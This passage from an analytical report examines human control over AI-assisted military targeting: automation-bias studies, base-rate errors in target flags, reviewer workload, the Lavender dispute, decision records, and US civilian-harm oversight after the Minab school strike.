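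Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an early large experiment on this, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. After answering, participants usually received advice from what the survey described as a human analyst or an AI. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on its advice the most. However, the participants were members of the public, and they were tested in 2022.

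In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8.3% and 18.2%.

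The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which participants kept a correct first answer that the AI had confirmed, which is not a rejection.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing", and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the adviser described as tested was just as likely to be wrong, so the description alone swayed the cadets. The cadets also had some protection because they had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. Officers usually see the recommendation on a targeting screen first, so they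 may follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

The largest recent experiment with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information closed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

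This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers obey machines. It does not show that they check recommendations well, because people can trust an AI less than a human colleague and still trust both too much. An explanation that makes officers more willing to approve recommendations is useful only if it also helps them reject bad ones. The abstract does report "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's advice when the system explained its recommendations.

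Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed trainee Australian officers video clips of a person approaching a patrol and asked them to shoot or hold fire (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, 2024). Some clips carried labels made to look like an AI's, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, had no significant effect on the 54 participants in the first round or the 27 in a second round with blurred images. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trainees also remained highly confident when they chose wrongly, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that a check has worked.

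Research on serving senior officers is scarcer. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about imaginary AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. These officers did not trust AI uncritically, but the survey measured only what they said about it and did not test whether they would catch a wrong recommendation.

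*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted 60% to 80% of automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones. The military experiments found nothing close to that. Still, a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools of varying accuracy. A headquarters may therefore need to check its officers most carefully after the software has worked well for months.

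### When 94% accuracy means mostly wrong

One officer in Lushenko's survey wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Such a figure can be badly misleading, as the earlier example of a program for identifying fighters showed. Suppose a system examines 1,000 vehicles and buildings in a town, of which 50 are military. It finds 94% of the military ones and wrongly flags 6% of the rest as military.

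| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| Civilian | 57 | 893 | 950 |
| Total | 104 | 896 | 1,000 |

Of the 104 flags, 47 are right, or 45%. The system wrongly flags a small share of civilian objects, but there are nineteen times as many civilian objects as military ones. If the developer had tested the system on 500 military and 500 civilian objects, 470 of its 500 flags would have been right, or 94%. A commander who reads the test report without asking about the mix of objects would expect about one flag in seventeen to be wrong, but in this town more than half are wrong.

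A second check can correct most of these errors if it is independent. Suppose an analyst who is as accurate as the system examines the 104 flagged objects using a different source. The analyst would confirm about 44 of the military objects and 3 or 4 of the civilian ones, so about 93% of the confirmed flags would be right. If the analyst used the same image and made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 45%, even though the record would show two approvals.

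In The Cove's story of a commander with ninety seconds to decide, an ally's system shows a confidence score of 0.94. Such a score usually expresses how strongly an object fits a category the model has learned. The commander can treat it as a probability only if testers have confirmed that about 94% of objects with that score belonged to the category, and only in conditions that resemble the tests.

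Even a sound score measures less than the commander needs to know. The model may correctly identify a military truck that soldiers abandoned last week and a farmer is now driving. The score also doesn't account for the people in the house next door. So 0.94 is not the chance that the target is lawful, and the commander can't calculate that chance from the score alone.

### How many recommendations can a staff check?

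Suppose a headquarters receives 120 recommendations a day and a proper check of each takes 20 minutes, or 40 hours in total. Two reviewers working eight hours each have only 16 hours. If they check everything, they have eight minutes for each recommendation, and telling them to be careful doesn't give them more time.

It can accept fewer recommendations. The two reviewers can properly check 48 a day, so someone has to discard the other 72 or send them back for fresh information. If they were left in a queue, about 500 would build up in a week, many of them too old to use.

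It can add reviewers. Five people working eight hours each could check all 120, provided they are competent and get breaks. Recommendations tend to arrive in bursts, so five may be too few in the busiest hour. If all 120 passed review, a commander who spent ten minutes on each would need 20 hours.

Or it can raise the threshold a recommendation must meet before review, perhaps by requiring a second type of sensor or a target that matters to this week's plan. Recommendations below the threshold must stay off the target list. Letting high-scoring recommendations skip review would be dangerous, because some of the wrong flags will have high scores too.

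Real volumes can be much larger. Ukraine's Avengers system identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. At 20 minutes each, checking 12,000 assets would take 4,000 hours, a 40-hour week for 100 people. Not every asset it finds becomes a proposed strike, and Ukrainian officials say the system filters information for people and does not replace their judgement. The article still warns that exhausted analysts may approve what they can no longer evaluate.

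Commanders may feel obliged to use every target the software finds, but Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. He adds that armed forces have often held back because they lacked the capacity to do more. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany worry that AI removes this practical limit and so makes far greater destruction possible without any breach of the law. One of their proposals is to permit strikes that rely on such systems only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky accepts that "high value" would be hard to define, and that defenders might respond by moving their forces further in among civilians. A headquarters could still adopt a similar limit for itself because it cannot check more targets.

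### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known allegation of token checking concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that helps identify suspected fighters in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army relied heavily on Lavender's lists. The Cove summarises the reporting and the dispute over it, and gives the contested figures as about 20 seconds per approval, an error rate of 10% and a list of 37,000 people.

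If those figures were right, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At twenty minutes per name, the work would have taken nearly six years. A 10% error rate would mean that 3,700 people did not belong on the list.

The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It called the reported figures "baseless in fact" and said its systems aid human analysis and do not replace it. It said officers use such systems only in the intelligence-gathering stage, and that later stages include corroboration of the intelligence and review by legal advisers. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of strike decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that Israeli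 commanders were willing to accept.

The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because officers could have approved names quickly and lawyers could still have reviewed the attacks later. That later review could have caught a wrong name only if the reviewers had information that could expose it. The lawyers who reviewed Gospel's recommendations reportedly worked from the same target package as everyone else. To judge either system, an outsider would need to know how long reviewers had each file open, which other sources they consulted, and how often they refused approval. The published claims and denials do not settle these points.

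Lavender also shows how a commander's demands can affect reviews, which the experiments on bias cannot test. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* distrusted the AI, yet an equally sceptical unit could approve names in seconds if its commander demanded hundreds a day or had ruled that a certain score was enough. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures telling personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants would be a failure at senior levels, not a bias in the operator. Training individual reviewers would do little to correct that failure.

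### Could the proposed procedures change a decision?

The Cove's article suggests procedures that Australian units could try before their next exercise. A procedure is worth the seconds it takes if at least one possible answer would lead the commander to stop or delay the attack.

The first is a spoken confirmation, in which the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and any warning about the data, and the commander acknowledges each by name before authorising the strike. This could reveal that somebody has loaded a version of the model that the headquarters never tested. But hearing a confidence score of "zero point nine four" may reassure people more than it informs them. The confirmation would be more useful if the operator also gave the time of the last observation and named one source outside the model, and if the commander had decided beforehand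 which answers would stop the strike.

The article also proposes flags for doubtful data, for example when nobody knows where the data came from, when a partner supplied the recommendation, or when the model has recently changed. As proposed, a flag only adds to the documentation and triggers a later review, so it would hardly affect the decision to strike. A unit could fix this by requiring a second source for every flagged target. But in a coalition where partners supply most recommendations, nearly everything would be flagged and officers would soon stop noticing the flags. The partner flag should therefore mark something more specific, such as a partner's model that the unit has no test results for.

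The most promising proposal would require a second authority to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm, and any that a partner recommended. It is promising because it adds a person who can refuse. Its value depends on what that person knows, since two officers looking at the same screen may each rely on the other. The second authority should use a different source and record a view before hearing the first officer's.

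Finally, the legal adviser would put five questions to the commander.

| Question, in short | Answer that should stop or delay the strike |
|---|---|
| Can we verify that the target is lawful without the AI? | No, or only from the same sensor feed |
| Does the proportionality assessment hold against the estimate of civilian harm? | The estimate assumes an empty building, and nobody has looked |
| Where do the data come from, and which warnings apply? | Nobody knows, or the model has changed since its last test |
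| Do Australian rules of engagement allow this strike, whatever the partner's standard? | Only the partner's rules allow it |
| What would you ask if you had ten more seconds? | Anything the staff could find out before the target moves |

These are good questions, and the first is the most important because it covers what automation bias leads people to skip. But in The Cove's story, the adviser has only thirty seconds, or six seconds per question. The adviser should settle the fourth question before the shift begins and most of the third when the unit receives the model, which leaves ten seconds for each of the others. The last question is useful only if the commander is willing to take ten seconds for it.

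The article's remaining proposal, a review record for each AI-derived strike, may improve later decisions but comes too late for the strike it describes.

### When delay costs lives

Waiting for approval can also kill people. The Cipher Brief's article gives the example of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, a drone built to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. If dozens of attack drones arrived at once, some could get through while waiting for approvals and kill more soldiers and civilians. This is a strong argument for automatic defence against drones, which have nobody on board, although falling wreckage can still hurt people below. The argument is much weaker for a strike on a building or vehicle that may have civilians inside.

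The decision is harder when an attack would protect people but might hit the wrong target. Suppose a rocket launcher fires on a town every five minutes and each salvo kills two people on average. Software marks a vehicle as the launcher, and the staff thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a bus with thirty people on board. If the vehicle is the launcher, a ten-minute check would allow two more salvos, which would kill about four people. On average, striking at once would therefore save 3.6 lives (90% of four) and kill three civilians (10% of thirty).

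Those averages are so close that a small change in the guesses would reverse the answer. The law requires the commander to make every feasible check, not to decide by comparing the averages. The delay from a thirty-second call to the observer who saw the launch would lead to about 0.2 more deaths on average, but the call might rule out the bus. So the staff should look for the quickest check that could expose the mistake and know in advance whom to call. Meanwhile, the commander may be able to get people into shelters or move troops out of range.

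### When to refuse or postpone

However short the time, a commander should refuse the recommendation if the feasible checks leave real doubt about whether the target is military, or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The same applies if the software's label is the only evidence and nobody can say how reliable it is, or if the headquarters has not authorised the program for this kind of task. The staff can propose the target again once it has evidence of its own.

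Postponing the decision is right when a feasible check could still change it and the target will probably still be there. The commander should tell the staff what to find out and when to report back. Otherwise they may present the same recommendation an hour later with the same information missing. If a warning arrives in the meantime, somebody has to resolve it before the attack, and ignoring it can make the commander liable.

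Attacking after a brief check can be lawful and right when the available facts support it, the staff has done what it could in the time, and waiting would endanger people rather than just lengthen the software's queue. An attack on the rocket launcher would meet these conditions if the observer had confirmed the vehicle, even though nobody had time to study the model's test results.

In The Cove's story, the strike goes as planned, but the commander who authorised it still thinks about it six months later. The article attributes the good result to luck and ends by reminding officers, "You can say no." Officers will find that easier to believe if their superior says before the operation that letting a lawful target go will not count against anyone, and then keeps to that the first time an officer lets one go.

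## Showing afterwards that control was retained

An officer who approves an attack, or decides against one, may have to explain the decision months later to someone who was not there. An investigator will probably start with the software's log, which records who approved what and when, but even a complete and accurate log may not show that anyone was in control.

### What an approval log proves

People who say that a human stayed in control of an attack may mean that the human approved it, could have refused it, or exercised judgement about it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

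A name and a time in the log are good evidence that a person approved, though strictly they show only that somebody used the named officer's account. If the night shift at a headquarters shares one login, the headquarters cannot prove even that an individual officer's account was used.

Whether the officer could have refused depends on facts outside the log. To refuse, the officer needed time before the deadline, the authority to say no and a working way to stop the attack. Duty rosters, standing orders and radio checks can show that the officer had these. Earlier refusals are also evidence, particularly if they did not harm the careers of the officers who made them.

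Judgement is the hardest to prove because nobody can observe it directly. An investigator has to look for actions that an officer who simply trusted the program would not have taken, such as calling a patrol, moving the aiming point, or giving a reason specific to the building. Some officers think hard but write nothing down, so a sparse record does not prove that judgement was missing.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee this spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Approval logs could support that statement for every strike in the war with Iran without showing whether the officers had enough time or information to decide differently.

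*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents in business. Existing technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. The Cove article applies the point to Lavender, arguing that even if the Israeli military's account is right and its procedures were adequate, it did not document them well enough to withstand an independent review.

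### What the record should contain

A decision record is the preserved account of what a commander was shown, asked, considered and decided, and why. Khachatryan wants it to cover the information the system used, the options people considered or rejected, and how they weighed military advantage against civilian harm.

Software can save about half of this automatically. It should keep the model's version and settings, the inputs and their age at the moment of decision, the output as displayed, the alternatives on the screen, and the times. The inputs have to be copies, because a link may lead to a database that someone has since updated. The output should be saved as displayed because a warning in small grey type under a bright red box affects an officer less than the same warning in the middle of the screen. Running the program again can't replace these records, because a language model may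 give a different answer the second time.

People have to supply the rest: the questions they asked and the answers, the legal advice, any changes to the recommendation, and the reasons for the decision. The entry on legal advice should include the facts the lawyer had. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Where a headquarters has a policy adviser, the record should include that adviser's advice too, because a lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a town against the troops.

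A language model should not draft the commander's reasons for a decision. It would produce fluent arguments that the commander never considered, and an investigator could not tell them from the commander's actual reasons. One plain sentence from the commander is more useful if it names the fact that the decision rested on.

### A completed example

This invented record uses the planning assistant that the invented division authorised earlier, which may mark possible military vehicles for an analyst to check.

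| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Attack a rocket launcher beside a farm east of the river |
| Decided by | Deputy commander (name), who held approval authority that morning |
| Software | Planning assistant 4.2, authorised settings. In tests, 20% of the vehicles it marked as military were civilian |
| Inputs and age | Drone image, 17 minutes. Estimate of people at the farm, 5 weeks |
| Output as displayed | "Possible military vehicle" (screenshot attached). An analyst judged it to be a launcher |
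| Alternatives shown | From the staff: artillery now; a small guided missile once the vehicle is on the open road; keep watching |
| Questions asked | 10:13, to the forward observer. Did you see it fire? "Yes, at 09:50." Who is nearby? "Two adults and a child by the house" |
| Legal advice | 10:16. Lawful target on the observer's report. Do not use artillery while the missile is a feasible option |
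| Changes made | Rejected artillery, which the staff had recommended |
| Reasons | The observer identified the launcher without the software. It needs until about 10:50 to reload, so we can wait for the road |
| Conditions | Vehicle at least 300 metres from the house. Stop if anyone approaches or the observer loses sight of it |
| Time taken | Shown at 10:11, decided at 10:19 |
| Added later | Struck at 10:34. Footage shows no civilian harm. Nobody has visited the site |

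The deputy commander had half an hour before the launcher could fire again, and one alternative was to keep watching, so refusal was a real possibility. The best evidence of judgement is the call to the observer, who knew about the family when the program had no information about them. The deputy commander then rejected the staff's recommendation. An investigator can check all this by listening to the recording of the call and interviewing the observer.

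A weakness in the record is that the deputy commander approved the strike even though the estimate of people at the farm was five weeks old. Waiting for the open road made the estimate matter less, but if the artillery had fired and killed someone in the barn, that approval would have been hard to defend.

### Recording a decision made in seconds

Nobody can fill in thirteen entries in ninety seconds. The software can still save the version, inputs, display and times automatically, and a recording of the radio channel captures the questions and the legal advice. The commander only has to add one spoken sentence, such as "Observer confirms launcher, road clear, stop if the bus turns back, approved", which takes about five seconds. If the staff prepared the response the day before, the record can refer to that plan for the alternatives.

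Anything else can wait until the end of the shift, but it needs its own time stamp. Once people know how a strike turned out, they tend to remember having expected that result. A doubt an officer writes down at 02:47 is therefore much better evidence than the same doubt recalled after the casualty report.

Some officers will object that recording makes people hesitate or write for a future prosecutor. This is a real risk, but nobody has published a measurement of it for AI-assisted decisions. A headquarters could measure any delay by timing decisions in exercises with and without recording. It can also keep reviews meant for learning separate from those that could lead to punishment. After an aircraft crash, the US Air Force normally runs a safety investigation that can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate one for legal purposes.

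Summers accepts that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight while selecting targets at machine speed. He concludes that they should redesign it, because he sees good oversight as a strategic advantage. He does not measure this advantage, but his proposal to redesign oversight is practical. Automatic capture removes most of the delay caused by typing, which is wasted time. Delay is useful when an officer hesitates because they cannot think of a reason.

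A record can also protect the person who decided. In September 2009, the German colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, and civilians were among the dead. Klein said he had believed only insurgents were there, and German prosecutors closed the case. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated adequately. The judges noted that Klein's account was supported by evidence nobody could have manipulated, including recordings of radio traffic with the pilots and thermal images from the aircraft. Without those recordings, the prosecutors would have depended much more on his word.

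### Keeping the record safe

The headquarters that made the decision needs a copy of the record to learn from, but an office outside the commander's chain of command, such as an inspector's or a central records service, should also hold one.

Khachatryan calls for tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. One common method uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different hash. When the headquarters closes a record, it sends the hash to the outside office, which can later check whether anyone has altered the file. If each hash also covers the previous record, the office can detect a deletion because the next record's hash no longer matches. Officers make corrections by adding dated entries, never by overwriting. These measures can't detect a false entry made before the record closed.

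The Cove leaves each unit to decide how long to keep records. Units should not decide this, because the Rome Statute sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes and a unit may no longer exist by the time a case begins. The ministry should set the period, and keep records of attacks with reported civilian harm for decades.

Investigators may also want to rerun the model on the same inputs. They can't do this if the supplier has withdrawn the model or the armed force has removed it, as the Pentagon ordered for Claude. A contract can require a sealed copy of each model used in operations. If the supplier refuses, the saved outputs and test results are the only evidence of how the model behaved.

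### When the record becomes a shield

Critics of record-keeping worry that commanders will use a completed form to excuse a bad decision. A commander can point to a ticked "alternatives considered" box, and staff who know which words satisfy a lawyer will soon use them every time.

The Cove rightly warns that an institution can check whether the operator followed the procedure without checking whether the operator was still thinking clearly. Requiring more signatures does not solve this, because signatures from a lawyer, an engineer and a commander prove only that each of them signed.

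Specific entries make the habit easier to catch. If 390 of 400 records give "no civilians observed" as the reason, a reviewer can check how many of those attacks had anyone observing. Names and times let the reviewer compare the record with phone logs and other people's memories. An entry they show to be false becomes evidence against the commander. Courts and inspectors should give credit only for what they can confirm in a record.

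### Measures and their traps

The easiest measure of human control is the share of recommendations that officers reject. By itself, a rejection rate such as 2% (20 of 1,000 recommendations) shows almost nothing about whether officers kept control.

| Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones among the 20 rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 20 | 0 |
| 20 (2%) | 0 | 20 |
| 100 (10%) | 20 | 80 |

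The officers in the top row caught every error, those in the middle row rejected only good advice, and those in the bottom row rejected only bad advice but let 80 errors through. A commander who sees only "2% rejected" cannot tell these cases apart. Setting a target would make things worse, because officers who must reject 5% of the advice will do so even if less of it is wrong.

Average checking time can mislead as well. If commanders approve nine plans after 20 seconds each and a tenth after 47 minutes, the average is five minutes. A reviewer should look at the shortest times, and remember that a file can be open without anyone reading it. Counting how often commanders change a plan can also mislead, because even moving a start time by five minutes counts as a change.

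Exercises give better evidence because the organisers know which recommendations are wrong. If they plant 40 errors and the staff catch 30, the catch rate is 75%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. A second headquarters that caught 34 of 40 would not be clearly better. With 160 errors and the same 75% catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 68% to 81%.

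The organisers must also count how many sound recommendations the staff rejected, because an officer who rejects everything catches all 40 errors. The frequency of errors also affects the result. In a 2005 laboratory experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A staff that catches 75% of errors in an exercise with many errors may therefore do worse when errors are rare. To plant 40 errors at a more realistic rate of 5%, the organisers need 800 recommendations. At five minutes each, that is about 67 hours of work for one officer, so the organisers have to spread the test over a team or several exercises.

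Planted errors belong only in exercises, because in an operation a crew could attack a false target before the message withdrawing it arrives. For real operations, reviewers can draw a random sample of past decisions and investigate them again with fresh sources. The unit under review should not choose the cases. If reviewers find 6 wrong approvals in 100, the true rate is probably between 3% and 12%. The sample should also include refusals, so that the headquarters can learn how often it turned down a sound recommendation.

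### Reviewing the attack afterwards

The Cove proposes an after-action review for strikes that AI recommended. The unit would record the model, its confidence score, the evidence used to verify the target, and any warning about the training data. A higher headquarters would then combine the records and use them to revise doctrine.

Combining reports from different units is the most valuable step. A unit that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may blame a tired analyst. If six units have made the same mistake with the same model, the fault is probably in the model, and the higher headquarters can warn the other units. This works only if units also report the mistakes they caught in time, since those will usually outnumber the strikes that went wrong.

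A review also has to find out what happened on the ground. Aerial footage may not show people under a collapsed roof, so reviewers need reports from hospitals, residents and aid groups. They also need a place to store those reports with the decision records, which the Pentagon was building until 2025.

### What the Pentagon's inspector general found

In 2022 the US Department of Defense adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The department's internal watchdog published an evaluation of the plan on 13 May 2026 (DoD Inspector General, 2026). By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had not fully completed any of them by the deadline at the end of September 2025.

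Slow hiring and weak direction had already delayed the work when, in February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed heavy cuts to the programme. The defence secretary had still announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as though he had. Staff left, and the steering committee stopped meeting. The Army stopped funding red-team instructors, who teach people to challenge a plan from an outsider's point of view, and a data platform that would have standardised and stored reports of civilian harm. Developers had finished three of the platform's five planned test releases, and it was on track for first use in October 2025.

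The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security made the stronger claim that the evaluation reveals violations of policy and federal law. The Pentagon's policy chief partly agreed with the recommendations but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence, and listed the recommendations as unresolved.

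These findings concern staff, policy and data rather than AI, but they are relevant to decision records. The steering committee had tracked progress with a tool into which each command entered its own results. A policy official told the inspectors that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had checked the entries, but the inspectors could not access the tool to confirm this. A headquarters that uses a dashboard to report on its own human control risks the same dispute over whether its data are reliable.

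The plan had also required the Joint Staff to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for degrees of certainty. The inspector general doubted that the work done would achieve this, but the Joint Staff disagreed. Until the words have a fixed meaning, a record that describes a target as "probable" also needs to give the degree of certainty as a number.

Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, citing The Intercept, reports that staff fell from 40 people to nine during 2025 at the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and from ten to one at Central Command. The original article, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to Truthout, personnel also use Maven to assess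 where civilians are, which is a poor check on targets that come from Maven.

Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August that the cuts might be partly reversed because of the backlash (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*).

### The September hearing in Congress

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), includes decision-support systems among the hearing's subjects and mentions concern that people are losing meaningful control over life-and-death decisions. It lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance, but no Pentagon official.

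Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told a commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Their testimony supports the distinction between approval and judgement, but it is expert opinion. Outside witnesses could not tell the commission's members how long American officers had spent on particular recommendations, and the commission cannot legislate on what it hears.

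Other members are trying to change the rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, bringing planning software under the directive for the first time. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines this proposal and several others as emerging safeguards. A week after the hearing, Briseño's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials, telling them that the rush to adopt AI may have led to faulty operations.

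### What is known about Minab

On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Lyngaas and *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) describe it as an American strike. Iranian state media said at least 168 children were killed. Human Rights Watch wrote that the strike had reportedly killed over 150 civilians, most of them children.

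Whether AI played any part is a separate question, and in the spring Just Security called the extent of its contribution "not yet clear". Some Democrats in Congress pressed the Pentagon to say whether AI was partly at fault, but their questions are not evidence that it was. Truthout mentions reports that service members used AI to help select the school and bypassed warnings about faulty targeting, but these remain allegations because Truthout relays them second hand. Lyngaas's sources said that AI tools flagged potential targets during the war. A program could therefore have flagged the school, but their account does not show that one did.

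None of these accounts is the finding of an official inquiry. In August, Human Rights Watch was still calling for a war crimes investigation. Truthout, again following The Intercept, reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre may not investigate the strike.

Good records would help an inquiry choose between several explanations. A model might have labelled the building as military. Analysts might have listed it years earlier from outdated information, and software might have carried the entry forward. A program might have wrongly estimated that the building was empty. AI might also have played no part. The inquiry could use the saved inputs and their age to distinguish the first two explanations, and the output as displayed to test the third. A record of the questions people asked would show whether anyone had tried to find out what the building was.

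The inspector general's evaluation became public the same week that the American commander overseeing the war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the abandoned database could have helped corroborate them. It also quoted the former head of harm assessments at the civilian-protection centre, who called the evaluation a "whitewash" for playing down the damage.

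### Who is able to check?

| Who checks | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Sees the full record at once and can stop the next attack | Judges its own people and sometimes its own orders |
| Inspectors | Can read secret files and compare many units | Can usually only recommend |
| Courts | Can compel evidence and punish | Hear few cases, often years later |
| Parliaments | Control money and can change the law | Depend on the ministry for most facts |
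| Allies | May hold their own intelligence and can withhold support | May lose access if they press too hard |

The chain of command has to check first because nobody else can act within minutes. The weakness is that commanders may judge their own forces. After the 2015 hospital strike in Kunduz, the general in charge of the forces involved decided what measures most of the officers would face.

Inspectors are best placed to judge whether control was real across a headquarters. In May 2026, the DoD Inspector General announced an evaluation of the whole targeting cycle at US Southern Command, which directs the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific. Such an evaluation can look at time, staffing and refusals as well as approvals. But Just Security notes that one inspector general was suddenly dismissed and that the successor's earlier ties to the administration raised doubts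 about his independence. The civilian-harm evaluation was critical despite this upheaval, though the department could leave its recommendations undone.

Parliaments have the opposite problem. Congress can order the Pentagon to do almost anything, but learns about strikes largely from the Pentagon. The annual casualty report it sent to Congress in August counted 153 civilians killed in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), and left out everyone killed in the boat strikes. Human Rights Watch adds that 18 further incidents were still under investigation. The Intercept reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers had written to Hegseth in July that the cuts left the Pentagon unable to comply with its civilian-harm duties, but a letter from a minority party does not oblige anyone to reply.

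Courts and parliaments can make up for each other's weaknesses. In the German tanker case, prosecutors examined the colonel's criminal liability, and a parliamentary inquiry exposed the strike to public scrutiny. The judges in Strasbourg gave weight to that inquiry. Allies can add a check before the next operation by asking for a model's test results and for access to records when their own intelligence or bases contributed to a strike. A small ally may hesitate to ask if it depends on a larger one for air defence.

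Routine oversight would probably work best with an inspector who has standing access to a random sample of decision records and reports to a parliamentary committee as well as to the minister. The committee can then act if the ministry ignores the inspector's findings.

### Secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to keep much of a decision record secret. It may reveal an informant, the quality of a satellite image or a weakness in the model that an enemy could exploit. Outside scrutiny is still possible, because inspectors and some legislators already read secret files, and the public can read a redacted version. The inspector general's evaluation was published with redactions that left its main findings intact.

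Governments decide what to redact, and they may remove embarrassing details as well as those that would identify sources. A second official from outside the command concerned should therefore approve each redaction. Suppliers can also claim that details of a model are trade secrets, so investigators' right to see them has to be in the contract before an incident occurs.

A government can usually say whether AI helped select a target without exposing a sensor or an informant. American officials have demonstrated Maven in public and told Congress how many people use it, so saying whether AI helped select the target in Minab would reveal very little to an enemy.
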